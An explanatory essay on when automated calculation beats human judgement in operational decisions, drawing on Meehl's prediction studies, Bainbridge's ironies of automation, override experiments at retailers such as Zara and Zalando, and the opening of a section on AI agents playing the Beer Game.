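# Automated calculation and human error in operational decisions

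## The argument for calculation, and how to count the errors

An *operational decision* is a repeated decision that keeps an organisation running, such as how much milk a shop orders for tomorrow, which alarm a control room acts on, or which flight plan an air traffic service accepts. People used to work these out from tables, forms and experience, but software now calculates many of them. Sometimes the output takes effect without review, as when an order goes straight to the supplier. In other cases the software is a *decision aid*, which recommends or flags something and leaves the final decision to a person. For example, a program proposes forty cartons of milk, and the shop manager confirms or changes the number. Changing it to sixty would be an *override*, a decision to replace the software's output with one's own.

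The usual argument for using software in operational decisions is that people make mistakes. A clerk types 400 for 40, an operator at the end of a night shift forgets to check a valve, and a planner who ordered thirty cartons on Monday orders forty on Thursday from the same figures. A calculation with the same inputs gives the same output at any hour. The strongest version of the argument holds that even a rested, experienced expert combines evidence less well than a simple rule does. Researchers have tested that claim since the 1920s.

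### Experts against formulas

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 recorded facts, such as the type of crime and the length of sentence, were favourable or unfavourable, without weighting them. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from the book that made this research famous, gives the hit rates. Two of the psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of their forecasts of success, against 76% for the count, but in only 30% and 51% of their forecasts of failure, against 69% for the count. They also left an unknown number of cases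 as doubtful, while the count covered every prisoner.

A later study compared how well university counsellors and a clerk predicted first-term grades at the University of Minnesota. The clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers, further test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, while the clerk's correlated at 0.45 and 0.70. Grove and Meehl call the difference for men significant, but Meehl's original book found no significant difference between the methods. The book's conclusion looks safer because the sample included only 73 men. Even on that reading, the interview and extra paperwork gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

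That book was *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl gathered between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly they are selected. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Grove and Meehl report that a statistical error had inflated the results of the one exception and that it should have counted as a tie. Meehl was more careful in 1954 than his reputation suggests. He pointed out that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, relapse into crime or recovery from psychosis, and he thought a sweeping conclusion premature.

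William Grove and his colleagues have since searched the literature in English for studies that compared human judgement with a mechanical rule in predicting health or behaviour. They found 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl treated a gap as decisive if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the expert. The full account, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), reported that the formula's average advantage was about 10% and that it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

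If anything, the tally understates the case for formulas, because in most of the studies the expert had all the formula's data and more, and in none did the formula have more. Experience made little or no difference. The eight studies that favoured the experts share no subject or profession, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the experts' extra information. The data do not rule out that they are real exceptions that nobody has yet characterised. In the 64 ties, the case for the formula is mostly its lower cost. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as a clerk applying a formula under supervision.

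One study in Meehl's book helps explain why experts lose to such crude rules, because it separates judging the features of a case from combining them. Skilled readers of case files rated particular features of each case, and a rough formula combined their ratings. On 47 fresh cases, the formula's predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.52. The same readers also made overall forecasts from the same interviews, and those forecasts had no validity. So the readers could identify the features that mattered but could not combine them into a useful forecast. According to Grove and Meehl, this is probably because people give the facts poor weights and apply even those weights inconsistently from case to case.

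These findings apply only partly to stock orders and alarms. The mechanism is the same, since a planner who weighs last week's sales, the weather and a holiday must also combine several pieces of information. But the studies compared predictions of human health and behaviour, and scored each method by its average accuracy on cases where the data were already available. They did not test what happens when a sensor fails or a file arrives in the wrong format, and an average does not show whether errors occur singly or all at once.

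Experts should sometimes override a formula when something unusual turns up, but their overrides tend to be wrong. In Meehl's broken-leg case, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and anyone who learns that he is in a hip cast should override it. Grove and Meehl accept this exception but show that it justifies few others. Expert and formula have the same hit rate in the cases where they agree, so if experts were right more often than not in the cases where they disagree, they would be more accurate overall, and they are not. A broken leg is a plain fact with a near-certain consequence, whereas most grounds for an override are less clear and have less certain consequences.

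Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in the argument. Many disagreements come from inconsistency rather than deliberate overrides, and these could obscure the benefit of a smaller number of good overrides. They advise overriding rarely, with a high threshold, but knew of no study that had tested this advice.

### What the operator has left to do

Meehl and Grove compared experts and formulas as alternatives, but in most workplaces a person stays on to back up the software. In *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper mainly about the control rooms of process plants, Bainbridge (1983) asks what work remains for that person. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Designers also leave operators whatever tasks they "cannot think how to automate". In practice, operators have to watch the system and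 take over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation reduces their chances to get it. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice sends it swinging above and below the target. This kind of physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. This is *skill loss*, a decline in a person's unaided performance after a period of working with automation. Another example is a planner who has accepted proposed orders for five years and can no longer work one out alone. Skill loss is made worse by the fact that operators take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

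Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must step in within a minute has no such preparation. Bainbridge also reports a concern that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would have no way to acquire those skills.

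Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that if the computer has the job because human judgement is not good enough for it, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its outputs to accept. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task".

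Her paper relies on argument and examples, with few measurements, and she says that people who have figures on designer errors are reluctant to publish them. Its argument has nevertheless held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review, examined three fields in which technology plays a critical role and concluded that computers had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes the premise of the case against people. It argues that the variability engineers try to eliminate is also an asset, because few of their own procedures and designs would work without it.

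Bainbridge's argument is compatible with Meehl's evidence that a rule beats or matches a person on average in ordinary cases, because she is concerned with rare cases that the rule was not designed to handle. She does not want the machines switched off. She demands a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and says that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she recommends simulator training or a short period of hands-on control in every shift. An organisation needs a *fallback* for such failures: the people, skills and equipment that take over when the automation stops. A warehouse has one if its staff can still pick orders from printed lists.

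### The arithmetic of a human check

Keeping a person in place to check the output sounds as though it could only help. Whether it does depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that the person corrects, and *o* the share of correct outputs that the person spoils. Wrong outputs that slip through make up *a*(1 − *c*) of all decisions, and spoiled outputs make up (1 − *a*)*o*. The pair's error rate is therefore

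*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*o*

Without the check the error rate would be *a*. The check lowers it only if

*ac* > (1 − *a*)*o*

or in words, if the person rescues more decisions than they spoil.

Suppose software is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 decisions, the software makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 80 of them, leaving 120, but introduces 98 new errors among the 9,800 correct outputs. The total is 218 errors, or 2.18% of cases. If the reviewer working alone would err in 5% of cases, the software and reviewer together do much better than the reviewer alone but slightly worse than the software alone. A manager who compares this arrangement with the old one, in which the reviewer worked alone, will see errors fall by more than half and may credit the review for the improvement, even though the software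 alone would have made 18 fewer errors.

Rearranged, the condition requires the ratio of *c* to *o* to exceed (1 − *a*)/*a*. This threshold rises steeply as the software improves, which makes the condition demanding.

| Share of outputs that are wrong (*a*) | *c* must be more than this many times *o* |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer in the example spoils more outputs than they correct, even though they are 40 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. At 0.1%, almost any rate of needless overrides is too high. A check therefore works better when it concentrates on the outputs most likely to be wrong. If the software can pick out a batch in which a fifth of its outputs are wrong, the same reviewer will correct far more outputs in that batch than they spoil. Grove and Meehl's point about the broken leg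 uses the same inequality in reverse. They infer from experts' failure to beat the formula overall that *ac* does not exceed (1 − *a*)*o*.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, as when a pharmacist finds a dose suspiciously high but lets it stand because the program calculated it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on one set of difficult questions, people who saw a model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. Acting on wrong automated advice is a *commission error*, such as giving that dose to a patient. Missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it is an *omission error*, such as overlooking a hot pump because no alarm sounded. Both errors keep *c* low, while distrust causes harm through *o*.

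Distrusting an accurate model can do a lot of damage. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people who saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time. They would have scored about 89% if they had accepted every prediction. They must therefore have overruled roughly one in seven of the model's correct predictions, or more if they also corrected some of its errors.

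*READY or Not* (2026) cites a similar result from a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The lie-detection paper summarises earlier evidence that collaboration tends to help where people already outperform the AI and to hurt where the AI is ahead. There are clear exceptions, though. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases who used an AI tool generally did better than either the tool or unaided reviewers. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its incorrect advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help got 81.7% right. People alone got little more than a third right, and even a perfect choice of the best AI on the team for each question would have given only about three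 quarters. The AI systems in that study made many errors, so people had many chances to correct them.

The design of the check matters as well as the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two arrangements across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When there was a disagreement and the AI was wrong, people with advice rejected its answer in 80% of cases, and tiebreakers did so in 47%. The tiebreaker arrangement was still more accurate overall. People with advice were also reluctant to give up their own answer when the AI was right, and it was right far more often than it was wrong. These rates cover only disagreements, so they are not *c* and *o* themselves, but they show the same trade-off as the formula.

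A reviewer also catches fewer of the software's errors when both tend to fail on the same cases. If a blurred reading misleads both, the reviewer will pass the error however carefully they look. A reviewer with a 5% error rate on ordinary work may therefore have a much higher one on the outputs that need correcting. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a formal model whose terms include the correlation between human and machine errors and how well each party's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

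### Errors that arrive together

So far every error has counted the same, regardless of when it occurs. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day. Clerks get one decision in 1,000 wrong, at random, or about 10 a day. A program makes no errors on 999 days out of 1,000 and gets every decision wrong on the remaining day. It also averages 10 errors a day.

The clerks would make more than 25 errors in a day about once in 150 years. When they make errors, customers complain and a supervisor corrects the orders. The program makes 10,000 errors at a time. Staff who can find and repair 50 wrong decisions a day would easily keep up with the clerks' errors, but would need 200 working days to correct the program's. Each error probably also does more harm when many happen at once, because a shop with a wrong order can borrow stock from its neighbour only if the neighbour's order was right.

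A trial may not reveal this. The program has about a 69% chance of running for a full year without its bad day, so in most years an honest evaluation would find no errors. Such a program is a *brittle system*, one that works well on the inputs it was built for and fails abruptly on others. For example, an ordering program might handle every normal delivery file but misread all quantities when a supplier changes the layout.

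Reviewing each decision is a poor defence here, as we can see by applying the formula to each day instead of to the average. On 999 days *a* is zero, so the reviewer can only add errors. At a spoiling rate of 1%, the reviewer adds 100 errors a day, or 99,900 over the whole period, to save at most 10,000 on the bad day. Even that saving would not materialise, because a reviewer used to making a handful of corrections cannot make thousands before evening, so *c* falls sharply on the day when it matters most.

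A *guardrail*, which is a fixed limit on what an automated system may do regardless of what it has calculated, fits the problem better. An example is a block on any order more than three times last year's largest. A guardrail rarely interferes on ordinary days, and it can stop a whole batch of wrong outputs at once if they are extreme enough to cross the limit, but plausible wrong outputs will pass. Bainbridge described a related problem in control rooms, where automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

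A second computer helps only if it fails on different days from the first. Two systems that each fail on one day in 1,000, independently of each other, will both be down on one day in a million. Two copies of the same program reading the same file will both be down on one day in 1,000, so the second copy adds cost without reducing the risk. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several components at once, including the backup. When it happens, only a separate fallback remains, and the more reliable the software has been, the longer the people who run that fallback have gone without practice. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the automated systems that need human intervention least often may need the largest investment in training.

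## Shop and warehouse staff who overrule the software

Retailers have since tested Grove and Meehl's advice that experts should rarely override a formula. A chain can apply its managers' changes to the software's orders in some shops, ignore the changes in others, and compare the profits.

### How the software arrives at an order

When a supermarket orders a chilled lasagne, for example, the software first forecasts demand. An order placed tonight arrives in two days, and the next delivery comes three days later, so tonight's order has to keep the shelf stocked for five days. The shop sells 12 a day on average, so the forecast is 60.

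Actual demand will differ from 60, so the software adds a *safety stock*, a reserve in case customers want more than the forecast. Its size depends on how much sales vary and on how much more a missed sale costs the shop than an unsold lasagne. Suppose daily sales have a standard deviation of 4, so they typically fall about 4 above or below the average. If each day's sales are independent, the standard deviation over five days is 4 × √5, or about 9. If a missed sale costs four times as much as a leftover, profit is highest when the stock has a 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, chance of covering demand. With a bell-shaped spread of demand, the stock must be 0.84 standard deviations above the forecast to reach 80%. This adds about 8 lasagnes, for a target of 68.

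The order quantity is the target minus the stock the shop already has or has on order. With 31 lasagnes on the shelf and none on order, the shop needs 37 more. They come in cases of six, so the software proposes 42.

Across a thousand items, automated ordering eliminates a clerk's forgotten orders, typing errors and day-to-day inconsistency. The software can also account for empty shelves better than most people do. If the shop sold its last ten lasagnes by noon, demand that day was more than ten, and the program can estimate the missed sales from the morning's rate of sales.

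The software cannot detect errors in its inputs. If thieves have taken 20 of the 31 lasagnes on record, the shop has 11 and should order 60, but the program still proposes 42. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (2025) examined about 24,000 items in 11 stores and found that errors in the stock records were associated with perishable goods and frequent restocking. In a comparison without full randomisation, a stock count raised a store's sales by 11%. An employee who sees a half-empty shelf and orders more than the software proposes is correcting such an error.

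### A year of ignored overrides

The clearest test of overrides comes from a chain that sells replacement car parts across the United States. Its buyers decide which parts each shop stocks. This is difficult because a car has about 30,000 parts, most of them fit no other model, and a shop turns over its stock only about once a year. A customer whose car will not start goes elsewhere if the shop does not have the part.

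The company built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each shop from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. It flagged poor sellers for removal, which would free shelf space for better ones. The buyers could veto these removals and vetoed more than half of them.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with the company to test whether the buyers had knowledge that the tool lacked. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company honoured the buyers' vetoes in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others for 12 months, across more than 30,000 products. Because the selection was random, the difference in profit measures the effect of the vetoes rather than of better shops or buyers.

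The shops that honoured the vetoes were 5.77% less profitable. The vetoes raised profitability by more than 23% for products in their growth stage but lowered it for mature and declining products. The losses outweighed the gains because most car parts are mature or declining.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think buyers can add information about new parts, which have no sales history for a forecast to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them directly from the manufacturer. The chain therefore sees little of the early demand, but the manufacturer sees all of it. The chain's buyers talk to their contacts at these manufacturers constantly and can ask how a part is selling. For a part that has been on the shelves for ten years, the sales record already contains most of the relevant information, so a buyer who insists on keeping the part has little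 to add. The evidence for this explanation comes from interviews. The trial showed where the vetoes helped, but it could not test the explanation because it did not vary what buyers heard from suppliers.

If the company had looked only at the average, it would have abolished the veto and lost the gain on new parts. In terms of the formula for a human check, the average combined one group of decisions in which the buyers rescued more than they spoiled with a larger group in which they did the opposite. George Mason University suggests a different division of labour, in which buyers choose the products and the algorithm distributes them among the shops.

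The results suggest a distinction between informative and uninformative overrides, and the rest of the evidence supports it. An *informative override* uses information the software lacks, such as a supplier's remark or the sight of an empty shelf. An *uninformative override* comes from habit, an incentive, a misreading of the figures, or trouble carrying out the instruction. Both appear in the records only as a changed number.

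Incentives also play a part in another study of a car-parts retailer, which four accounting researchers summarise in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* (January 2024). This retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, and an average shop can hold about 25,000 of them. In the one product category studied, managers overrode the model's stocking recommendation about 48% of the time. The researchers judged that in 38% of all decisions managers overrode the model when they probably should not have, and that in about 10% they failed to step in when they could have improved on it. By subtraction, only about one override in five was a good one.

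The managers were somewhat selective about when they overrode the model. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for one that was five years old, and the researchers found that discretion improved decisions where history was short or demand volatile. But some of the shops belonged to independent owners, who were careful with their cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for these shops and for the company's own, but 37% of the overrides for independent shops were downward, compared with only 7% for the company's. Many of the parts that managers took off the list for independent shops would probably have sold. The managers were passing on the owners' preferences, which contained no information about demand. The company did not ignore the overrides in any randomly chosen shops, so the study's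 findings about individual decisions are less certain than Kesavan and Kushwaha's profit figures.

### Ordering early, late or too little

The car-parts buyers decided whether to stock a product at all, but store managers more often decide when to reorder and how much. For *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (2025), Li, Wang and Xu introduced ordering software in some shops of a Chinese convenience-store chain and left the others unchanged. The trial covered about 20 shops, each stocking some 1,000 items, over more than six months of 2019 (Chong, *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, August 2026). The chain could not afford an elaborate system, so the software forecast demand by averaging recent sales (a moving average).

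The software placed smaller orders than the managers had, and placed them earlier, while more stock was left. Service levels, which measure how reliably goods are available, improved by 2.9% without any extra inventory. Ordering time fell 36.5%, from 72 minutes a day to about 45. Managers had ordered in the shop, between customers, so that they could look at the shelves. Most now ordered from home or on the way to work, and Chong reports that they overlooked fewer items.

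Managers still departed from the recommendations, in ways that depended on the product. They ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the software recommended. In interviews, they said they expected a rise in demand that the system had not yet picked up. Moving averages do have this weakness, because they respond slowly to sudden changes. If a shop sells 20 bottles of water a day and a heatwave lifts that to 34, a seven-day average has risen only to 22 after the first hot day. A manager who has seen the weather forecast, or who knows that the office next door is holding an event, can order for 34 at once. With slow-moving items, managers tended to delay recommended orders because they worried about being left with the stock.

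Li and colleagues conclude that managers' discretion complements a simple algorithm. Their experiment cannot establish that, because it compares managers who had the software with managers who did not. No shop followed the software alone, so nobody knows whether the overrides added to the 2.9% or reduced it. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the abstract of a 2022 talk that appears to describe the same experiment, is much less favourable to the managers. It reports that they complied least when the algorithm was most precise, and most when it was least precise and their own judgement would have been more useful. The abstract calls this a "compliance trap" and suggests that managers probably feel able to do without help when demand is steady, and turn to the software when it is erratic. If that is right, the heatwave orders are real but not typical.

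Store managers also override automated orders to spread out the work of unpacking. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined 19,417 combinations of item and store at a supermarket chain and found that managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. An ordering formula that leaves out the cost of unpacking will look wrong to whoever has to organise it, so the manager's override is informative even if the demand forecast was perfect.

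Some overrides start from a misunderstanding of the sales figures. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* (2025 or later), Özdemir and Tenhiälä analysed 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals in an upmarket European supermarket chain. Staff cut the software's proposed order more often when the product had run out in the past week (21% of cases) than when it had not (15%), although one would expect them to order more after a product runs out. Adjusting for other influences narrows the gap to about two percentage points.

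Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute this to *censorship bias*, the tendency to treat sales as demand even when the product sold out. The software accounts for customers who wanted a lasagne when none were left, and proposes a bigger order. The employee sees only the recorded sales, thinks the proposal is too high and reduces it. The staff had no obvious financial motive for doing so, because they earned a fixed salary plus a bonus linked to the store's annual profit.

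In their model, a product whose order staff had cut after a recent stockout had a 37% chance of running out again before the next delivery could arrive. If staff cut the order without a recent stockout, the chance was 15%. Part of the difference arises because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again whatever anyone orders. Cutting the order after a recent stockout raises the risk further. Staff were even more inclined to cut proposals that were large compared with their own recent orders, but those cuts did less damage.

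These two recent studies provide little evidence about overrides of machine-learning forecasts in particular. The convenience stores used a moving average, and the supermarket's software supplier keeps its algorithm secret.

### Old habits at Zara

Training might correct a misreading like this, but Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, had a more stubborn problem because its managers already had their own method. At the end of each season, the chain sells off its remaining clothes in a campaign of 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager per country sets the prices, usually every week. Before the software arrived, these managers divided the remaining stock by current weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would outlast the campaign. With 300 shirts left, sales of 50 a week and four weeks to go, the stock would last six weeks, so the manager would cut the price. Managers also liked to bring two groups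 of clothes down to the same price. Company rules then required the groups to stay together, so managers had one decision to make each week instead of two.

This method empties the shelves but does not always earn the most money. A shop with 100 coats might be able to sell 80 of them at €60, for €4,800, or all of them at €40, for €4,000. Zara's software forecast demand and searched for the prices that would maximise revenue, even if some stock remained. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it gradually elsewhere and left the final decision to the managers.

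Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, followed the results through seven campaigns between 2010 and 2013. In the first, managers of countries where Zara owned the shops accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices, and managers of franchise countries accepted 46.4%. Managers who overrode the software often cut a price that it had recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended markdown was zero, while managers chose a median markdown of 19.9%.

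The pattern of overrides matches the old method. For each extra week that the stock would last at the current rate of sales, the chance of an override rose by about one percentage point. Incentives cannot easily explain this pattern, since the managers' incentive pay rose with revenue, which the software was maximising. Workload had a mixed effect. Each additional price group raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points where Zara owned the shops, but there was weak evidence that it lowered the chance in franchise countries, perhaps because managers there left the harder problems to the software.

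Zara tried to change the habit by changing the screen, which had always displayed stock and speed of sales prominently. In the summer of 2011 it added a revenue score, which made no measurable difference. A year later, it added the manager's own score for the same week of the previous year as a point of comparison. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by 9 to 10 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own shops.

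This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The company changed every screen at the same time, so something else that affected franchises in 2012 could account for part of the rise. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also found that the managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations improved the most, by 15 points, while those who had accepted the most fell by nearly 5. Some of these changes would have happened without the new screens, because people who score unusually high or low in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next.

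The cost of the overrides to Zara is uncertain. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue, but those managers may have differed in other ways. The best evidence that the software's prices were better is still the 2008 pilot, which covered only two countries.

### Instructions that are hard to carry out

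Warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had less discretion than Zara's managers but still overrode their software. A packing algorithm told them which items to put into which box and in what order. Its designers had concentrated on using the space in each box well, but a tightly filled box may be hard to pack in a few seconds, so the worker takes a bigger one.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures made packing slower. They distinguish between information deviations, in which the worker knows a better solution than the algorithm, and complexity deviations, in which the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction precisely. Özdemir and Tenhiälä note that Sun and colleagues count a switch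 to a smaller box as an informed choice, which makes sense because the switch is possible only if the items fit.

Blocking a complexity deviation would still leave the worker with a box that is too hard to pack. Sun and colleagues instead trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. For the packages the model flagged, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

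About four in five of the switches therefore remained. But some of the apparent human error in the experiment, which the usual argument for automation would blame on workers, came from instructions that took no account of the people who had to follow them. Changing the software removed that part of the error.

Another way to reduce overrides is to include workers' own forecasts in the algorithm. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment in a drinks vending-machine business. Workers were on average reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but were more willing once it incorporated their forecasts. The software can then use what workers know in its calculations, which could make some overrides based on that knowledge unnecessary.

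### Choosing which overrides to block

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested whether it could tell valuable overrides from harmful ones before they took effect. Its algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, based on weekly forecasts of demand at 15 discount levels. Category managers, who specialise in a small part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that discount with a larger one. They know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they always apply the same discount in every country, even where customers would have paid more.

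*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. In each experiment, the company blocked the managers' discounts for a random selection of products. For the first, the researchers used the company's forecasts to predict the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price. They ranked the managers' discounts by the difference and included only the worse half, because blocking those seemed less risky. That left about 32,000 products in 12 countries. The experiment lasted 15 days, and the managers did not know about it.

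Blocking these discounts raised prices by 30%. Revenue fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because profit started low, since half of these products would have made a loss at the managers' prices. The benefit of blocking was also greater for the overrides that the forecasts had ranked lowest.

The second trial blocked every override, good or bad, on 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. It had no significant effect on profit, so the case for stopping managers from changing prices is weaker than the first trial alone would suggest. Among the products that managers had marked down, blocking raised prices by about 14% and cut revenue by 38%. The estimated effect on profit was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Huelden and colleagues then divided these overrides by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced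 profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, as in the first trial, but the result was not statistically significant.

A forecast could favour the manager's price over the algorithm's, even though the algorithm used forecasts to choose its price. Huelden and colleagues explain this by the guardrails on the algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which protect the company when a forecast is unreliable. A manager can exceed those limits. So in some of the best overrides, the software's own figures already supported a deeper discount, and the manager's independent judgement made it safe enough to go ahead.

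Both trials were short for a business that sells by the season. Clothes that stayed in the warehouse because Zalando had blocked a discount still had to be sold later, perhaps at a lower price, and two weeks of data cannot show what they eventually sold for.

A company without Zalando's forecasts could use a simpler rule. Özdemir and Tenhiälä examined 842 orders that staff in two further supermarkets had cut below the software's proposal, 154 of which had led to a stockout. They calculated what would have happened under three alternative rules, in which the software blocked cuts of less than eight units (the average size), cuts of more than eight units, or any cut to a product that had run out in the past week.

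| Cuts refused | Number refused | Of these, cuts that had led to a stockout | Extra profit per €1 of extra stock cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 549 | 111 | €0.61 |
| Large cuts | 293 | 43 | €1.55 |
| Cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | €4.26 |

The last column follows from their estimates of profit and inventory cost. Refusing small cuts prevents the most stockouts but costs more than it earns, because most of those cuts were harmless and saved the shop some waste. The rule based on recent stockouts interferes least and is the most profitable. It works because it applies when staff are likely to be misreading the figures, regardless of the override's size.

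These results are simulated from past orders. They leave out customers who would have bought a similar product instead, which would make a stockout less costly, and the loss of goodwill, which would make it more costly. Even the best rule would have refused 77 cuts that did not lead to a stockout, some of which may have been based on good information. Özdemir and Tenhiälä suggest that it might be enough for the software to warn employees that the product had recently run out, while still letting them cut the order.

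## A simulated supply chain run by AI agents

The ordering programs in these shops always worked out the same order from the same sales figures, a consistency no manager could match. Researchers are now testing software that lacks this consistency. A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in words. It usually chooses those words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task step by step and acts on its own decisions, for example by placing an order.

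Several teams have tried AI agents on the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from MIT that shows management students why supply chains swing between shortage and surplus.

### How a small change in demand grows

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Each week, every player ships what the firm below has ordered, if there is enough stock, and then decides how many cases to order.

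In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had agents play a version of the beer game in which an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week. A *backorder*, a case that a player owes but cannot yet ship, costs $1 a week. The players share the goal of keeping the whole chain's costs low, but they cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

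Suppose every player orders up to a target, as the supermarket software did for the lasagne, but without a safety stock. With a three-week wait and weekly orders, the target is four weeks of expected sales. Each player subtracts anything it owes from its stock. When an order differs from a player's forecast, the player moves the forecast only a quarter of the way towards the order. At first everyone expects to sell four cases a week and has 16 cases in stock or on order.

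In week 5, customers want eight cases, which leaves the retailer with eight. The retailer raises its forecast from four to five, so it now needs 20 cases and orders 12. A week later, the wholesaler receives this order for 12 instead of the four it expected, and has four cases left. It raises its forecast to six, so it needs 24 cases and orders 20. By the same arithmetic, the distributor orders 36 and the factory brews 68.

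| Week | Customers want | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 24 | 68 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 36 |

Customers wanted four more cases a week, and the factory brewed 64 more. Each firm doubled the increase because it had to replace the beer it had sold and also build up a larger reserve. Production then fell, and by week 12 the factory was brewing only about four cases a week, although customers were still buying eight.

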